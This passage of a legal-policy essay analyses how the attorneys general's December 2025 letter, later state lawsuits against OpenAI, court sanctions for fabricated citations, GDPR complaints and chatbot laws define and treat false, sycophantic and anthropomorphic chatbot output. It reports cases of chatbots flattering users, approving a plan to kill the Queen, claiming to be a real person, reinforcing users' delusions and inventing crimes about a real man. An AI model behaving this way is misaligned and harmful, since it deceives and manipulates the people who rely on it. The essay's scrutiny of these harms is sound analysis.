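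In 2024, NIST promised future revisions and a glossary. According to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST is revising the main framework and in April 2026 published a plan for a supplement on critical infrastructure. The page still lists the July 2024 supplement on generative AI, with no replacement.

### The attorneys general and "delusional outputs"

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general from U.S. states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (state attorneys general, 2025; Digital Policy Alert, *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*). The letter matters because attorneys general can sue companies that break consumer protection laws.

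In footnotes, the letter defines a delusional output as "either false or likely to mislead the user", and says the term "includes anthropomorphic outputs". A model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", especially by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. Neither definition requires anyone to hold a belief, let alone keep it despite contrary evidence.

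The official definitions cover different things:

| Output | Confabulation (NIST) | Delusional output (letter) | Sycophancy (letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong train time, stated confidently | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's claim to be a real person | Yes | Yes | If it makes the claim to win approval |
| A true but one-sided answer to a paranoid user | No | Only if it is "likely to mislead" | If it selects the facts to please the user |
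| "Very wise", about a plan to kill the Queen | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| A summary that silently corrects its source | Yes | Probably not | No |

This use of "delusional" is very odd because it covers any false output. A wrong train time counts as delusional even if the user checks the timetable and catches the train.

A chatbot's claim to be real qualifies both as false and as anthropomorphic. The attorneys general quote one that wrote "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". But they don't define "anthropomorphic", so the word might also cover "I'm happy to help" or a character's lines in a story the user asked for.

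The one-sided answer is the hardest case. Suppose a man who is certain the police are following him asks about surveillance, and the chatbot gives him accurate reports of the police watching people and nothing else. Nothing in the answer is false or anthropomorphic. A lawyer could argue that it is still likely to mislead, since true statements can give a false impression by omission. The company could reply that an ordinary person would read the same reports without alarm. The definition refers to "the user", which favors the lawyer, but it doesn't settle whether the company has to know anything about that user.

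The sycophancy definition fits this case better if the chatbot chose the reports to agree with him, like the factual sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model. It is also the only one of the letter's two definitions that clearly covers encouragement without a factual claim, such as the Replika chatbot's approval of Jaswant Singh Chail's plan. But it describes what a model pursues, which is hard to establish from a single reply.

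The attorneys general also use "delusions" in its ordinary sense. They complain that chatbots encouraged users' delusions, and later ask companies to report where models could exhibit "bias, sycophancy, or delusions". A reader could easily confuse delusional outputs with outputs that make people delusional. The letter's list of harms includes a case that shows the difference, that of the man who poisoned himself with bromide. If ChatGPT did recommend bromide, that advice was a delusional output in the letter's sense, but his delusion came from the poisoning.

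### Which demands depend on the definition

The letter makes 16 demands and asks the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Nine of them refer to sycophantic or delusional outputs, or to sycophancy and "delusions". The three most important are:

- **Testing.** Companies should test models before release to ensure that they don't produce "potentially harmful" outputs of these kinds.
- **Recall.** They should withdraw a product if they can't stem "dangerous" ones.
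- **Notice.** They should promptly tell users who were exposed to "potentially harmful" ones.

When these three apply depends largely on their adjectives. A wrong train time is false, but it would rarely be dangerous enough to justify recalling a chatbot. The notice demand could still be awkward to carry out, because a message about "delusional output" might sound like a diagnosis to the user who receives it, and a paranoid user might take it as a sign that someone is reading the conversation.

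Another demand has no such limit. The attorneys general ask companies to log incidents publicly as part of detecting and responding to sycophantic and delusional outputs. If a chatbot answered a billion questions a day and got 1% of them wrong, it would produce ten million delusional outputs a day under the letter's definition, and the few that mattered would be almost impossible to find in the log. The attorneys general presumably don't want this, since they suggest a 24-hour response only for "high-risk" outputs.

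The other seven demands don't mention either term, and they don't depend on calling outputs delusional. They include permanent on-screen warnings about harmful outputs, outside audits, and separating safety decisions from revenue decisions.

The definition of "delusional output" therefore matters much more than the word "delusional". Replacing the term with "false, misleading or anthropomorphic output" would leave all 16 demands unchanged, but narrowing the definition could change up to nine of them. The demands are not law under either definition. The attorneys general rely on duties their states already impose to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online.

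They also still fault the companies, despite using the clinical word. They blame a training method in which people rate a model's answers, because it can reward agreement over accuracy, and they want named executives to be responsible for the results.

The word did spread, however. In response to the letter, the law firm Fox Rothschild advised businesses that adopt AI to assess "key risks, including delusion and bias". Someone who read only that checklist might not know whether "delusion" meant the AI's or the user's.

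### From the letter to the lawsuits

In the companies' first public responses, OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Microsoft declined to comment.

States took stronger action in 2026. Florida, whose attorney general had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on June 1. Later that month, several states served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of the subpoena's topics, which includes "model sycophancy" but not delusional outputs. The list is only a newspaper's summary, so the subpoena may have covered them under another name. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible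 user harm* that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. At least four of them, including West Virginia, had signed the letter. The eight states allege that ChatGPT gains users' trust by being agreeable and then reinforces their delusions, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports further allegations of dangerous medical advice and "encouraging paranoia." OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. The alleged conduct may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

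The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows how the letter's ideas change when a state has to fit them into existing law. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. This test resembles the letter's definition but is narrower, because the consumer must be acting reasonably and a statement isn't deceptive just because it is false. Florida also applies the test to OpenAI's public statements, not to each of ChatGPT's answers.

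The three examples therefore come out differently:

- The wrong train time is not deceptive by itself. But Florida argues that OpenAI deceives people by advertising ChatGPT as capable of complex tasks while knowing that it often provides false information.
- Claiming to be real fits Florida's theory well. The state alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics.
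- The one-sided answer doesn't fit the deception claim easily. Florida also sues for negligence, however, and a duty to design a safe product, test it and warn of its risks could cover a chatbot that feeds a user's fears with true statements.

Florida also objects that the company's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can provide "false, nonsensical, or hallucinated information", an objection that would be the same without the word "hallucinated".

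Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is a counterexample to United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates*, which argues that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by subtly shifting blame to the AI. The lawsuit uses the word but blames OpenAI, and it seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The word may still influence casual readers.

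In these lawsuits, "delusions" mostly refers to users' beliefs. Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money by drawing users "deeper into delusions". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky has sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its human-like characters encouraged delusions. In a private suit, Allan Brooks's *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses ChatGPT of "inducing him to experience delusions" although he had no history of mental illness.

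The literal use of the word is clearer, but the plaintiff may have to prove more. Brooks appears to be the man who stopped being certain of his mathematical discovery once Google's Gemini disagreed, so OpenAI could argue that he was mistaken rather than deluded. His lawyers could reply that being misled for weeks harmed him, whatever a psychiatrist would call it. If so, they might do better to describe what ChatGPT wrote and how it harmed him, without a diagnosis.

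### Who answers for an invented citation

Judges have several years of experience with false AI output, because lawyers keep filing it. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for filing "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". The lawyer who did the research said he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make up cases. Castel still fined him, because lawyers have a duty to check what they file, and because he and his colleague had stood by the opinions after the court questioned them. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

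Chief Justice John Roberts used the clinical word to explain an error without excusing the lawyers who made it. In his 2023 report on the federal courts, he blamed a shortcoming "known as 'hallucination'" for briefs that cited nonexistent cases, and added that citing such cases is always a bad idea.

Fines have continued. The Florida Attorney General cites a California lawyer who had to pay $10,000 and a Florida lawyer whom a court fined $1,000 and ordered to stop working on the case. Mark Klingensmith, a Florida appeals judge who raised concerns about invented citations in 2024, has since observed that filings with AI misuse have increased.

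"Hallucination" fails as an excuse because lawyers have a duty to read a case before citing it, and why the citation was false makes little difference. The word may even make a lawyer's position worse, because it is harder to claim surprise at a fault that has a name everyone knows. The same could be true for developers. The eight states argue that the harms from ChatGPT were foreseeable, and it is difficult to call a fault unforeseeable when a government agency listed it among 12 risks in 2024. But any well-known name, including "false output", would have this effect.

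Who gets the blame depends more on who is in court. Florida writes that ChatGPT "made similar mistakes" for a New York lawyer who was fined $5,000, which makes the lawyer sound like a customer with a faulty product. The judges who impose such fines hold the lawyers responsible. These positions are compatible, since a judge deciding whether to punish a lawyer isn't deciding whether OpenAI's advertising was honest.

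Companies can't easily avoid liability by blaming a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay. Ordinary law on misleading statements was enough to decide the case.

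### False statements about real people

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides an even clearer test, because it requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to correct or erase errors.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. The second, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It mixed this with correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children.

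When noyb announced the second complaint, it used the phrase "AI hallucinations", but its legal argument doesn't depend on the phrase. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It doesn't matter whether the model was guessing, whether it would give a different date tomorrow, or whether anyone believed the answer. The GDPR is therefore stricter than Florida's deception law about a wrong birthday, but it doesn't cover the wrong train time, which isn't about a person.

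Warnings to users about possible errors also have different effects under different laws. A taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are helpful but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy. A year later, a Georgia state court took them into account when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen the warnings, had other reasons to doubt the answer, and soon established that it was wrong.

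In both places, what mattered was whether the warning told users that the answers could be false. A company that wrote only "this chatbot may hallucinate" might be taking a legal risk, since a user who didn't know the AI sense of the word could argue that the warning was unclear.

### What chatbot laws regulate

Early US laws on chatbots mostly describe conduct. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Both laws also require a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. In August 2025, Illinois restricted the use of AI to provide therapy.

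The main clinical term in the New York and California laws is "suicidal ideation", which they use literally to describe a person. Neither law makes a duty depend on whether a model hallucinates or an output is delusional. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes the word "anthropomorphic", so that word helps determine which products the law's duties apply to.

These laws handle the chatbot that claims to be real better than the letter does, because they specify what the operator has to tell the user and when. They do nothing about the wrong train time, which is probably sensible. They also do little for the man who thinks the police are following him, because he could be reminded every three hours that he is talking to a program and keep reading accurate, alarming reports in between.

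A legislature that wanted to help him might borrow the letter's vocabulary. Maas warns that laws can become ineffective when a defined term doesn't match the lawmakers' goal, and that courts in many jurisdictions interpret terms by their ordinary meaning. A ban on "delusional outputs" could run into either problem. If the law didn't define the term, a court might look for something resembling a delusion and ignore a chatbot that gave a wrong dose. If it used the letter's definition, the ban would cover every wrong train time, and lawyers could still argue about whether it covered the one-sided answer. A more useful law would require developers to test whether a chatbot selects different facts for users with opposite views, and to publish the results.
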